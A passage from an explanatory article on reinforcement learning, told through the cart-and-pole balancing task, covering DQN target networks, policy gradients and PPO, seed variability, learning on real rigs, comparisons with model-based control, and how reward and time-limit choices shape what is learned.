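The other addition is a target network, an older copy of the network that supplies the value of the next state. In a table, changing Q(s, a) doesn't change the entries for the next state. In a network, raising one value also raises the other because the two states are so similar. In an extreme case, the network always gives both states the same value. If that value is 50, the reward is +1 per step, and γ = 0.99, the training target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. Once the value reaches 50.5, the target has risen to about 51.0, and both keep rising towards 100, however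 soon the pole really falls. With a frozen copy, the target stays at 50.5 until the program next updates the copy. This slows the feedback without removing it, and gives the network time to learn from actual falls.

### Deriving the policy gradient

Learning values is an indirect way to find a policy, because the agent has to estimate the returns of both pushes fairly accurately just to find out which is larger. A policy-gradient method adjusts the probabilities of the pushes directly.

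Let w stand for the weights of the policy and τ for one complete episode, with all its states and pushes. The expected return is the return of each possible episode, weighted by its probability:

J(w) = Σ P(τ) G(τ)

The agent wants to know how J would change if it changed each weight slightly. This list of rates of change is the gradient, written ∇J. The weights affect only the probabilities, so ∇J = Σ ∇P(τ) G(τ). No agent can go through every possible episode, but a rule of calculus, ∇P = P ∇ln P, turns the sum into an average:

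∇J = Σ P(τ) ∇ln P(τ) G(τ) = E[∇ln P(τ) G(τ)]

An agent can estimate an average by running episodes. The probability of an episode is a long product, in which the policy's probability for each push alternates with the environment's probability for each next state. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms don't depend on w, so they disappear from the gradient, and the equations of motion disappear with them:

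∇ln P(τ) = Σ ∇ln π(a_t | s_t)

Two changes make the estimate less noisy. A push can't affect rewards that came before it, so the program multiplies each term by the return from that step onwards, G_t. It also subtracts a baseline b(s_t), usually a critic's prediction of the return. The resulting rule is:

w ← w + α [G_t − b(s_t)] ∇ln π(a_t | s_t)

The difference in square brackets estimates the advantage of the push, which is how much better things went than expected. A positive difference makes the push more likely in that state, and a negative one makes it less likely. Williams (1992) named rules of this form REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* and showed that they follow the gradient of the expected reward. He called the last factor the "characteristic eligibility", according to *EE227C Final*, a student report on the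 method. This factor has the same role as the eligibility in the 1983 actor.

The baseline doesn't change the average update, but it can greatly reduce how much the updates vary. Suppose an agent pushes left or right with equal probability, and the return is always 30 after a push to the right and 20 after a push to the left. For a single weight whose input is 1, the last factor is +0.5 for right and −0.5 for left. Without a baseline, the updates are proportional to +15 and −10, which average +2.5. Subtracting a baseline of 25 from each return changes both values to +2.5.

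### One push and its effect

The simplest policy for the pole uses only the angle and the angular velocity. It pushes right with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁θ + w₂θ̇

For this logistic policy, the last factor of the rule is the inputs multiplied by 1 − p after a push to the right, or by −p after a push to the left. Anderson used the same multiplier, q − p, to train his actor in 1986.

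Suppose the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right and is falling to the right at 0.2 rad/s. Both weights are zero, so p is 0.5. The agent happens to push right, which is the correct push. The pole then stays up for 35 more steps when the baseline was 25, an advantage of +10. With a step size of 0.01, the new weights are:

w₁ = 0.01 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0025

w₂ = 0.01 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01

In the same state z is now 0.0025 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002125, and the probability of pushing right has risen from 0.5 to about 0.5005. The update also lowers the probability of pushing right to about 0.4995 when the pole leans and falls to the left by the same amount, whereas updating a table would not have changed the entry for that state.

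It would take about 2,400 updates like this one to raise the probability to 0.9, even if every update came from a push to the right with an advantage of +10. In practice, some updates raise the probability and others lower it. Suppose a push to the right lengthens the episode by one step on average compared with a push to the left, while luck and later pushes make the returns vary with a standard deviation of 10. The useful part of each update is then proportional to 0.25 and the random part to 5, which is 20 times as large. Averaging over 400 independent updates shrinks the random part only to the size of the useful part. The method needs many episodes because the updates from a single episode all depend on the same fall, so they are far from independent.

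The basic method also has to discard its experience quickly. The derivation averages over episodes produced by the current policy, so steps collected under an old policy no longer give the right gradient.

### Limiting each change

A larger step size would speed up learning but make it riskier. With a step size of 1 in the same example, the weights become 0.25 and 1. The probability in that state rises only to 0.55, but for a pole leaning 0.1 radians and falling at 2 rad/s it jumps to 0.88. If the agent had instead pushed left and got lucky, the same update would have lowered that probability to 0.12. The agent would then have collected its next episodes with a bad policy, and those episodes would have been of little help in correcting the mistake.

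John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published a remedy in 2017, proximal policy optimization (PPO). The program collects a batch of experience and then trains on it several times. For each stored push, it calculates the ratio ρ between the push's probability under the new policy and its probability when the agent made it. It then adjusts the weights to increase the average of:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

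A is the advantage, and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, if a push had a probability of 0.5 and a positive advantage, raising the probability above 0.6 does not increase the formula's value any further. If the advantage is negative, the same is true of lowering the probability below 0.4. Taking the minimum leaves changes in the wrong direction unclipped, so if training on other states raises the probability of a bad push to 0.7, lowering it still increases the formula's value. Clipping removes the gain from large changes but does not prevent them, so training on other pushes can still move a probability past the limit.

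After each batch, the current policy becomes the new point of comparison. The probability in the example could rise from 0.5 to 0.6 with one batch and to 0.72 with the next. Santana describes PPO as one of the most widely used and effective methods for controlling robots and virtual characters. PPO normally uses a critic to estimate the advantages, so it descends from both the 1983 program and REINFORCE.

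### The standard exercise

In 2016, OpenAI released Gym, a free library of test environments that included the cart and pole. Every environment used the same few commands. One started an episode, and another carried out an action and returned the new state and the reward, which for the pole was +1 per step. A beginner could test a program on the pole within minutes and then try it on another task by changing a name in the code.

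Gym also fixed the physics, the starting states and the limits. Earlier researchers had each chosen these for themselves, which made their counts of failures hard to compare. The first release stopped episodes at 200 steps, and a later one at 500. Success in the longer version usually means an average of at least 475 steps. *SNAPO* (2026) applies this standard over 20 test episodes.

The task is also popular because it runs quickly. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024), each run of a deep Q-learning program on small tasks like this one took about 20 minutes on an old processor. That made it practical to repeat the same experiment 250 times.

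### Learning curves

Chen, Squillante and colleagues (2024), in *A General Control-Theoretic Approach for Reinforcement Learning*, trained several programs, with five runs each, on the 200-step version. The table gives the average return and the standard deviation across runs.

| Episode | Linear policy | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27 ± 8 | 26 ± 15 | 20 ± 1 |
| 100 | 27 ± 7 | 49 ± 22 | 20 ± 1 |
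| 200 | 51 ± 27 | 54 ± 32 | 19 ± 2 |
| 300 | 107 ± 67 | 102 ± 58 | 33 ± 21 |
| 400 | 139 ± 58 | 148 ± 66 | 81 ± 32 |

The linear policy did about as well as PPO, which fits the earlier finding that a straight boundary between left and right is enough. Chen and colleagues' own method, which builds on control theory, averaged 163 after 50 episodes and reached the maximum of 200 in every run by episode 150.

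The first 250 episodes, in which DQN appears to learn nothing, lasted only about 20 steps each, or about 5,000 steps and 100 seconds of simulated time in total. PPO kept the pole up for longer, so it had more than twice as much practice in its first 250 episodes. In 1983, Politis and Licata had made the same objection to counting episodes.

The spread between runs grows as the programs learn. At episode 400, PPO's average score plus one standard deviation is 214, which is above the maximum for an episode, so the runs can't be spread symmetrically around the average.

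### The same program with different luck

The runs in such an experiment use the same program and settings and differ only in the random seed, a number that determines every random choice the computer makes. According to Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, the seed sets the network's starting weights and affects the experience the agent then receives. Unlike a supervised learning program, whose examples don't depend on what it does, a reinforcement learning agent produces its own examples, so an agent that learns badly at first also gets worse examples to learn from.

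The 250 repetitions on the pole used DQN with the default settings of a popular software library. Each run lasted 100,000 steps, and Patterson and colleagues recorded the average return over all its episodes. About 70% of the runs clustered around 20, no better than random pushes, and the other 30% around 250. In 100,000 steps, a run that averages 20 completes about 5,000 episodes, while one that averages 250 completes only 400. The average over all the runs is roughly 90, but almost no individual run had an average near that.

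With these proportions, a researcher who tried three seeds would have a 34% chance of three failures and a 3% chance of three successes, so two researchers could run the same program and reach opposite conclusions about whether it works.

The settings affect how likely a run is to go well. Among the four step sizes that Patterson and colleagues compared on the pole, about 0.001 gave the best runs, about 0.002 the best average, and about 0.008 the fewest disastrous runs. They also tuned the settings of four programs and ranked the programs by performance. With three runs per setting, the ranking was wrong only 7% of the time on the pole, compared with 47% on another small task, swinging up a two-link arm. Large differences between programs can therefore show up on the pole despite the luck in individual runs.

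More training doesn't guarantee success either. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a standard DQN trained for 500,000 steps, almost three hours of simulated time, on the 500-step version. Three runs with different random seeds averaged 312, 355 and 324 steps, all below 475. A version revised with a language model's help scored 500, 500 and 354.

PPO's results also vary from run to run, though the best evidence comes from other tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran it with 100 seeds on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, swinging a hanging pendulum up and holding it there, 30% of the runs failed. The usual summary, the average plus or minus one standard deviation, gave a range that excluded the failed runs. On 21 tasks that PPO and three other methods could all learn to some degree, the gap between PPO's 5th and 95th percentile runs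 averaged 29% of the possible range. In the paper's supervised learning tests, the gap was never more than 5%.

Researchers had known about the problem for years. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) warned that even averages over several seeds can mislead. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) highlighted the earlier paper's most surprising result, in which ten runs of one program, split into two groups of five, gave learning curves that seemed to come from different programs.

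### What carries over to other tasks

None of the update rules in this section refers to a cart or a pole. The table separates these rules from the choices people still make when applying them.

| Method | General rule | Chosen for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Update towards the reward plus the best next value | Regions, step size, exploration schedule |
| DQN | The same update, with replay and a target network | Network size, memory size, how often to refresh the copy |
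| Policy gradient | Raise the probability of actions with a positive advantage | Form of the policy, baseline, step size |
| PPO | The same, with clipped changes | Batch size, passes through each batch, clipping range |

For all four, a designer also chooses the state variables, the available actions, the time between decisions, the discount factor and the reward. Gym's version of the pole task comes with most of these choices already made, so even a short program that learns the task depends on them. The two families also differ in the actions they suit. Q-learning can easily pick the better of two pushes, but it has no simple way to find the best force when the strength can take any value. A policy-gradient method can instead learn the average and spread of a bell curve and draw its force from that.

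People often keep the same settings for many tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood used the same settings for all their PPO runs, with a clipping range of 0.2, a discount factor of 0.99, and ten passes through each batch of 8,192 steps. Patterson and colleagues tested this practice on two deep versions of Q-learning, trying 48 combinations of step size, memory size and refresh interval on the pole and five other small tasks. One version seemed reliable when they chose the best combination for each task, but when they required a single combination for all six, it did worse than random actions on two.

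## 1992 to 2026: learning on real equipment

Nearly all the programs so far learned on simulated poles, where a fall does no damage and the next episode starts at once. Larsson and Bernhardsson studied a physical pendulum in 1989 but found that BOXES would learn too slowly on it. Jervis and Fallside (1992), in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, described what they believed was the first reinforcement learning program to train on a real pendulum in real time. They used the actor and critic of 1983, which learned to balance only as a by-product of avoiding the penalty for a fall.

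The program improved with practice and needed a manageable amount of computing. But it learned only some of its parameters, and Jervis and Fallside had to set the others carefully by hand before it could control the pendulum. They concluded that such a program suited only small problems, which other methods would probably handle better, and that harder problems needed a more powerful way of learning. In a doctoral thesis, Jervis (1993) then proposed a new algorithm based on neural networks.

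### What changes when the pole is real

On real equipment, someone has to stand the pole up again after each fall. Anderson's 1987 network failed about 8,000 times per run. At ten seconds per reset, those failures would take 22 hours to reset, compared with 12 minutes for the 70 or so failures of the program with 162 regions. A machine can do the resetting, but it still takes time. Nils Morozs ran Q-learning with eligibility traces on a pendulum at the end of a rotating arm, and a second controller swung the pendulum back down before each new episode. The program took several days to learn to balance the pendulum for a minute.

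Sensors also make small errors, which matter most for the velocities. If a rig measures only angles, the program must calculate the angular velocity from two successive readings. If those readings are 0.02 seconds apart and each is wrong by 0.001 radians (0.06 degrees), in opposite directions, the calculated velocity is wrong by 0.1 rad/s, about a third of the change a full push produces.

Commands also reach the motor late. If a push takes 0.04 seconds to arrive, two earlier pushes are still on their way when the agent chooses the next one. Suppose the pole has just started to fall to the left after a push to the right, and the two pending pushes are also to the right. By the time a corrective push to the left takes effect, the pole is falling three times as fast. The four state variables no longer determine what happens next, because they leave out the pending pushes. *Low-cost Real-world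 Implementation of the Swing-up Pendulum for Deep Reinforcement Learning Experiments* (2025) describes a cheap apparatus for studying such delays, on which plain deep reinforcement learning algorithms could not solve the task.

### Reusing every step: neural fitted Q iteration

One way to need less practice is to learn more from each step. Riedmiller (2005), in *Neural Fitted Q Iteration*, started from the problem that Q-learning with a neural network often took tens of thousands of episodes. Riedmiller blamed the habit of updating the network after every step. The new method, a form of experience replay, stores all the steps and trains on the whole collection:

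1. Run an episode and store each step as a state, a push and the next state.
2. For every stored step, calculate a target from the current network: c + γ min_b Q(s′, b).
3. Train the network on all the targets by ordinary supervised learning.
4. Return to step 2 with the new network, or to step 1 for more data.

Here c is a cost, so the rule takes the smallest next value, whereas Q-learning with rewards takes the largest. The targets stay fixed while the network trains on them, which slows the feedback between neighbouring values, much as DQN's target network later did.

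Riedmiller tested the method in simulation and converted the steps into the time they would take on real equipment. The easiest task left out the track and required only that the pole stay up. The data came from episodes of random pushes, in which the pole fell after about six steps. With 50 such episodes, 23 of 50 runs produced a policy that balanced the pole for 300 seconds in every test. With 200 episodes, or two minutes of practice, all 50 runs did.

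In a harder task, the cart had to move to within five centimetres of the middle of the track and stay there. The first successful policy took 197 episodes on average, or 4 minutes 49 seconds of practice. The best policy in each run took almost ten minutes.

The method also worked on physical machines. The page *data efficient rl* shows it controlling the speed of a toy car in 2008 so that the car went as fast as possible without flying off the track. For Siemens' *Cartpole@CeBIT2018*, engineers drove a real cart with a game controller for ten minutes, or 30,000 steps of 0.02 seconds each. They then trained three kinds of policy on that recording, including one by neural fitted Q iteration. Training on a recording avoids the falls an untrained agent would cause on real equipment, but a person has to supply useful experience.

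But good results were hard to repeat. Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) write in *NFQ2.0* that the original method needed a lot of tuning on real equipment, and that someone had to pick out the good controllers from a sequence that varied in quality. They returned to the method with a cart built from standard industrial parts. They pieced together the original settings from several publications and personal communication, then changed them while keeping the steps above.

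| Setting | Original | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 20 and 20 | 256, 256 and 100 |
| Network for each new set of targets | Starts afresh | Continues from the last one |
| Passes through the data per set | 300, or until it settles | 8 |
| Discount factor | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| Random pushes | 10% throughout | 80%, falling to 5% |
| History added to the state on the real cart | The previous push | Several past states and pushes |

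The last change accounts for delay by giving the network the recent pushes, including any that have not yet reached the motor. The lower discount factor helps keep the estimates from growing without limit.

### Learning a model and planning in it: PILCO

A program can also use stored steps to learn a model of how the cart and pole move. It can then try out policies on the model, which takes computing time but doesn't make the real pole fall. In *PILCO*, Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) explain why this often fails when data are scarce. Many different models fit a few seconds of data, and a program that picks one of them will make confident predictions about states it has never seen.

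PILCO's model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each prediction as a bell curve. The curve is narrow near recorded data and wide far from them. Learning proceeds as follows:

1. Apply random forces to the cart and record what happens.
2. Fit the model, which predicts the change in the state from the current state and force.
3. Predict the whole episode under the current policy, one step at a time, carrying the uncertainty forward from each step to the next.
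4. Calculate the expected total cost and how it would change with each of the policy's parameters.
5. Adjust the parameters and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the cost stops falling.
6. Run the new policy on the cart for one episode, add the data, and return to step 2.

The cost of a state at a distance d from the target is:

c = 1 − exp(−d² / σ²)

The constant σ sets how close counts as close. If the prediction is a bell curve with standard deviation s, the expected cost in one dimension becomes:

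1 − exp(−d² / (σ² + 2s²)) / √(1 + 2s² / σ²)

If σ = 0.25 and a policy is predicted to end at a distance of 1 from the target, a program that ignores uncertainty in the prediction calculates a cost of 1.00000. A better policy, ending at 0.9, has the same cost to five decimal places, which gives the program almost no guidance on how to adjust the policy. With an uncertainty of s = 0.5, some of the prediction spreads over the target and the costs become 0.944 and 0.921, a large enough difference for the program to identify the second policy as better.

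Deisenroth and Rasmussen used a real 0.7-kilogram cart with a 0.325-kilogram pendulum, and forces of up to 10 newtons in either direction. The pendulum started hanging down, so the policy had to swing it up and then balance it in the middle of the track. PILCO learned both in a handful of episodes totaling 17.5 seconds of practice. In their comparison, every earlier method that started without expert knowledge needed at least ten times as much practice. Two of those methods, including Riedmiller's, had only balanced the pole.

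They also ran a simulated swing-up in which the program used the model's average predictions but ignored its uncertainty, and it failed to learn. The first random forces had never brought the pendulum near upright, so the model's predictions there were useless, but the program treated them as certain.

A separate simulated test in *Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics* (2017) gave similar figures for the swing-up, with a success rate of 92.5% after about four episodes, or 16 seconds. Learning from so little practice requires more computing. *Model-based Path Integral Stochastic Control* (2014) compared four methods on a simulated swing-up and found PILCO the slowest. PILCO's policies are also only locally best, meaning no small change improves them, and its model is reliable only where the cart has already been.

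*Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) gives a later account of the experiment with the real cart. The only task-specific choices the designers made were the form of the controller and the cost function. They supplied no equations of motion.

### From simulation to the laboratory

An agent can do all its practice in a simulator if a good one exists. *A Hybrid Approach for Reinforcement Learning Using Virtual Policy Gradient* (2021) reports training a network on thousands of simulated attempts, which ran orders of magnitude faster than attempts on real equipment. The trained network then balanced a real pendulum.

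In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) tested how well two policies trained in simulation, one for balancing the pole and one for swinging it up, worked on a real cart. "Zero-shot" means that neither policy trained further on the real cart. The simulator included the motor, gears and friction, and both policies set a voltage between −10 and +10 V every hundredth of a second.

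They used REINFORCE for balancing. The reward was 1 whenever the cart was within 0.2 metres of the centre and the pole within 0.2 radians (11.5 degrees) of vertical, and 0 otherwise. Each episode lasted up to 20 seconds and started with the pole leaning at most 4.6 degrees. Training stopped once the policy kept the pole up and the cart on the track for the full 20 seconds in 95% of 5,000 episodes.

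This policy worked on the real cart straight away. In five recorded tests, it quickly steadied the pole after gentle taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees. That was further than any starting lean in training and outside the range that earned a reward.

Swinging up was harder. Xu and Tran trained this policy with TD3, an actor-critic method for actions of any strength, and the following reward:

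R = −0.1(x/0.25)² − 0.4(ẋ/0.25)² − 10(θ/π)² − 0.1(θ̇/π)² − 0.01u² − 100B

Here u is the voltage, and B is 1 if the cart is more than 0.23 metres from the centre and 0 otherwise. The penalty per step is 10 for a pendulum hanging still and 0 for one standing upright at the centre.

The first policy succeeded in simulation, but on the real cart it broke a plastic wheel in less than two seconds. At one point the voltage went from −6.5 to +9.1 volts in 0.02 seconds, and the cart slipped as it changed direction. The reward penalizes large voltages but not changes in voltage, so switching between −10 and +10 volts brings the same penalty as holding either one. When Xu and Tran added noise to the simulation, they saw the same violent switching.

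They made three changes. The first was a filter that smooths the voltage:

y_{t+1} = y_t + (h/τ)(u_t − y_t)

The motor receives y instead of u. With h = 0.01 and τ = 0.3, the voltage moves a thirtieth of the way to the requested value at each step, so it can change by at most about 1.3 volts in 0.02 seconds. The second change was domain randomization, which gives the simulated cart slightly different physical properties in each episode so that the policy doesn't depend on exact values. The third widened this variation gradually at the start of training. Each run lasted 3 million steps, more than eight hours of simulated time.

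The table compares the resulting policies. The simulated tests used the strongest of three noise levels, and all the randomized policies shown trained with gradually widening variation.

| Properties varied | Range | Swing-ups in 100 simulated tests | On the real cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 82 and 83 (two runs) | Failed |
| Three properties of the motor | ±5% | 100 | Worked |
| The same three and friction at the hinge | ±10% | 88 | Failed |
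| All physical properties | ±10% | 88 | Failed |

All of these policies reached the upright position in every simulated test with less noise, so those tests did not reveal the failures. One policy kept the real pendulum swinging for 200 seconds without bringing it close enough to upright for the balancing policy to take over.

The total reward was an even worse guide. A policy trained with four varying properties, but without the gradual start, never reached the upright position in simulation. Yet its average reward in noise-free tests was −915, higher than the −1,329 of the version that always succeeded. A pendulum that hung still for the full seven seconds would score −7,000, so the failing policy's episodes probably ended early, when the cart ran off the track.

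The policy that worked usually took 15 to 40 seconds to bring the real pendulum from hanging to steady balance. In simulation, the pendulum came near vertical in about two seconds, but that measure didn't require it to stay there. Xu and Tran also wrote the rule for switching between the two policies by hand, with some tuning. When a harder tap knocked the pendulum down, the swing-up policy took over again and brought it back up.

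Training in simulation avoids practice on real equipment, but somebody has to know the equations of motion to build the simulator. Although the agent still doesn't receive these equations, an engineer who knows them can often calculate a controller directly.

### When the engineer's model is enough

The calculated controller is hard to outperform at balancing alone. The equations are nearly linear close to vertical, so a standard controller that responds to the error and its rate of change already works well. Paldanius (2026), in *Application of the REINFORCE Algorithm in Real-Time Inverted Pendulum Control*, trained a policy for a pendulum on a rotating arm but did not try to outperform ordinary control.

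Riedmiller's 2005 experiments seem to show the opposite. On the task of centring the cart, the cart was outside the target zone for an average of 133 steps under the learned policies, compared with 402 under a linear controller. But Riedmiller had designed the linear controller to be stable and to keep its forces within 10 newtons, not to be as fast as possible. The learned policies applied full force on every step and were trained to minimise the time outside the zone. A designed controller with the same aim would have made a fairer comparison.

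*To Learn or Not to Learn* (Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2026) proposes a test that engineers can run before training anything. They use an existing model and some recorded data to assess whether learning could improve on model predictive control. This kind of controller uses the model to plan a series of pushes, makes the first one, and then plans again from the new state.

The first part of the test estimates how much the model's errors matter. It simulates the ordinary controller alongside an imaginary one that knows every coming disturbance, and calculates the average of:

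1 − (cost with perfect knowledge / cost with the model)

A result near 0 means that better knowledge would hardly help, so the engineer can keep the model. If the result is near 1, the second part measures how strongly the errors, the gaps between predicted and recorded motion, depend on the state and the push, and compares this with what chance would produce. Purely random errors score 0, and an agent can't learn to predict them.

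Schulte and colleagues tried the test on three versions of a simulated cart and pole, then checked its recommendations by training agents. The last two columns give the control cost, where lower is better. The learned policies come from SAC, another actor-critic method, which did better than PPO in all three cases.

| What the model omits | Value of perfect knowledge | Pattern in the errors | Model-based control | Learned control |
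|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes to the cart's velocity | 0.11 | Not needed | 101.4 | 103.5 |
| Random changes to all four variables | 0.88 | 0.00 | 88.0 | 93.3 |
| Forces from the track | 0.98 | 0.98 | 104.2 | 96.3 |

In the second case, knowing the disturbances in advance would have cut the cost by 88%, but they were random, so no agent could learn to predict them. All five trained agents beat the model-based controller in the third case, but none did in the first two.

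The omitted forces in that case come from friction and from a track that isn't level:

F = −0.14 Mg tanh(v / 0.1) − Mg h′(x), with h(x) = 0.02 sin(2πx)

M is the total mass of 1.1 kilograms, v is the cart's velocity, and h is the height of the track, which rises and falls by two centimetres. Friction reaches about 1.5 newtons and the slope adds as much as 1.4, while the strongest push is 10. The track is steepest at the centre, where the cart is supposed to stop. A controller that plans for a level track will make the same small error in its pushes there each time, so an agent can learn to correct for it.

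Learning reduced the cost by only about 8% compared with a controller that had a wrong model, and the experiment didn't include a controller with a corrected one. An engineer who noticed the cart settling off-centre could measure the slope and the friction and add two terms to the equations. Schulte and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on a cart and pendulum, in which model predictive control did better when engineers could identify the system's parameters, and reinforcement learning did better only once the errors in the model passed a certain size.

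The test took about nine minutes in the first two cases, compared with just over three hours to tune and train the agents. It is more reliable for ruling out learning than for predicting that learning will work. PPO failed completely on the track with the omitted forces, even though the test had found a strong pattern. The evidence is also thin, because Schulte and colleagues tried five problems, including a chemical reactor and a small drone, and only one passed both parts of the test.

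Practice time would matter more on real equipment. Each SAC agent trained for 300,000 steps of 0.05 seconds, just over four hours of motion, on a simulated track that already included the friction and the slope. The search for good settings beforehand could take up to 69 more hours. For one cart on one track, measuring the track would almost certainly take less work. Learning is worth the effort when the model's errors follow a pattern that affects control but is hard to measure or write down, and when practice is easy to get or recordings already exist. Even then, the engineer can keep the model, because an agent can learn a correction to the designed controller's pushes instead of a whole policy.

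## How the choice of reward changes what is learned

Even a task as simple as pole balancing has more than one reasonable choice of reward. Sutton and Barto say the reward should specify the result, not the method. In their example, a chess program should be rewarded only for winning. If it were also rewarded for taking pieces, it might find a way to take pieces and still lose.

For the pole, their textbook gives two rewards that follow this rule. One is +1 for every step the pole stays up, and the other is −1 for a failure and 0 at all other times. They write that with either reward, the agent gets the highest return by balancing the pole for as long as possible. Whether the two rewards set the same goal depends on the discount factor and on how episodes end.

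### The arithmetic of the two rewards

Suppose the pole stays up for K steps and falls on the next one. With a reward of +1 per step and nothing for the fall, the discounted return is (1 − γ^K) / (1 − γ). With −1 at failure, it is −γ^K. For γ = 0.99 this gives:

| Steps before failure | +1 per step | −1 at failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 | −0.818 |
| 100 | 63.4 | −0.366 |
| 500 | 99.3 | −0.0066 |
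| No failure | 100 | 0 |

Every number in the middle column equals 100 plus 100 times the number to its right. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which of two returns, or two average returns, is larger, so the two rewards rank policies the same way even when episodes vary in length. The Farama Foundation's version, which also gives +1 for the step on which the pole falls, offers −1 at failure as an option. The extra +1 changes the multiplier from 100 to 99, which leaves the ranking the same.

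However, neither return ranks policies by how long they last on average. Suppose one policy always lasts 100 steps, while another lasts 20 steps in half its episodes and 500 in the other half, for an average of 260. With γ = 0.99, the steadier policy has the higher average return under both rewards (63.4 versus 58.8 with the first reward, and −0.366 versus −0.412 with the second). With γ = 0.999, the order reverses. The discount factor is therefore part of the goal, although designers usually treat it as a setting of the learning program.

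Without discounting or a time limit, the −1 reward for failure stops working, because a late fall gives the same return as an early one. Only a policy that never fails does better, and an agent with even a tiny chance of dropping the pole at each step will eventually drop it, so a beginner and a near-expert have the same return. Sutton and Barto pose a similar puzzle about a robot that earns +1 for escaping a maze and 0 otherwise, and shows no improvement. Without discounting, every escape is worth 1, however long it takes. Designers more often give −1 for every step in the maze, so that a quicker escape has a higher return.

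One pole reward gives 1 and 0 where the other gives 0 and −1, so the two differ by 1 on every step. If the task never ends, because someone stands the pole up after each fall and the agent carries on, adding a constant c to every reward adds c / (1 − γ) to the value of every state and changes nothing else. If episodes do end, the agent collects the constant more times in a longer episode. This is harmless for the pole, since the designer wants long episodes. In the maze, adding 2 to each reward of −1 would give the robot +1 for every step it stayed inside, so its best policy would be never to leave.

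A time limit can make the two pole rewards rank policies differently. For example, with the usual limit of 500 steps and no discounting, suppose policy A always drops the pole at step 490, while policy B drops it at step 10 in one episode out of 20 and otherwise reaches the limit.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average return, +1 per step | 490 | 475.5 |
| Average return, −1 at failure | −1 | −0.05 |

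The policy that fails every time scores higher under the first reward, because the return under that reward depends on the average number of steps. The return under the second reward depends only on the chance of falling before the step limit. Both policies meet the usual standard of success, an average of 475 steps.

Two reward schemes can rank policies the same way and still change how an agent learns. Q-learning programs often start with every action value at zero. With a reward of −1 at failure, zero is the highest possible value, so an agent that always picks the action with the higher value will switch to an untried push as soon as the first one leads to a fall. With +1 per step, any push that keeps the pole up is worth more than zero. The same agent would keep repeating the first push it tried in each state, and would need random pushes to try the other.

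### What "do not fail" leaves out

Neither reward depends on where the cart is, as long as it stays within the limits of the track. An agent whose cart is standing 2.3 metres from the centre with its pole upright gets the same reward as one whose cart is standing in the middle, although a small disturbance could push the first cart off the end.

In *Control-Optimized Deep Reinforcement Learning for Artificially Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Fivel, Rudman and Cohen (2025) changed the reward to keep the cart near the centre. The agent earned +1 only while the cart was within 0.1 metres of the centre. Outside that zone it earned 0, but the episode continued until the pole fell or the cart reached the usual limit. They trained the agent with PPO in 60 rounds of 4,000 steps, and simulated the motor that drives the cart.

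In round 32 the agent kept the pole up for all 4,000 steps, or 80 seconds, but its total reward was 240, so the cart must have been outside the zone for 94% of that time. The usual reward would have given this round a perfect score, leaving the agent nothing to improve. With the new reward it kept learning, and after round 35 its reward approached 4,000. The experiment has no matching run with the usual reward, so it can't show where the cart would have settled with it.

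Outside the zone, the agent received no more reward for keeping the pole up than for dropping it. Balancing was still worthwhile because the agent could then get back to the centre. With a discount factor of 0.99, even an agent that needed 200 steps to get there could expect a discounted return of about 13.

The usual rewards also don't depend on how smoothly the cart moves. The agent gets +1 whether the pole stands still or swings 11 degrees to each side, and whether the motor runs quietly or reverses at every step. On real equipment, smoothness can matter as much as balancing. Xu and Tran's swing-up policy broke a wheel partly because their reward included no penalty for sudden changes in voltage.

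### Time limits

Nothing that happens after the last step affects the return. A cart that drifts steadily at 0.2 metres per second with its pole upright takes 12 seconds to travel from the centre of the track to the end. It earns the full return of 500 in the ten-second version, although it would fail two seconds later if the episode continued.

A time limit can also mislead the agent during training. Suppose γ = 0.99, the reward is +1 per step, and the critic correctly predicts a return of 100 for a well-balanced pole that the agent could keep up forever. The episode stops at step 500. If the program treats the stop as a fall, it counts no future reward, and the temporal-difference error is 1 − 100 = −99. The actor then becomes less likely to repeat its last few pushes, even though they were good. If the program treats the stop as an interruption, it adds the discounted prediction for the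 next state, and the error is 1 + 0.99 × 100 − 100 = 0.

When the reward is −1 at failure, the mistake has the opposite effect. Suppose the pole is already falling at step 500 and the critic predicts −0.9. A program that treats the limit as a normal ending calculates an error of 0 + 0.9 = +0.9, so the actor becomes more likely to repeat the pushes that were leading to a fall.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of time limit. If the task really ends at the limit, the time remaining is part of the state and the agent should receive it as an input, because a balanced pole with one step to go is worth much less than one with 500. If the limit is only a convenience for training and the designer wants the pole to stay up indefinitely, the program should keep the predicted value of the state in which the episode stopped. The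 Farama Foundation's version supports this by reporting a failure as "termination" and a time limit as "truncation".

The two remedies lead to different behaviour. An agent that knows the task ends at step 500 has no reason to balance carefully near the end. Even pushing right every time takes nine steps to make an upright pole at rest fail, so if the pole is in that state with eight steps left, the agent can push in either direction at each step without failing. An agent trained to balance indefinitely would keep balancing through those steps.

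### Two poles and a shaking cart

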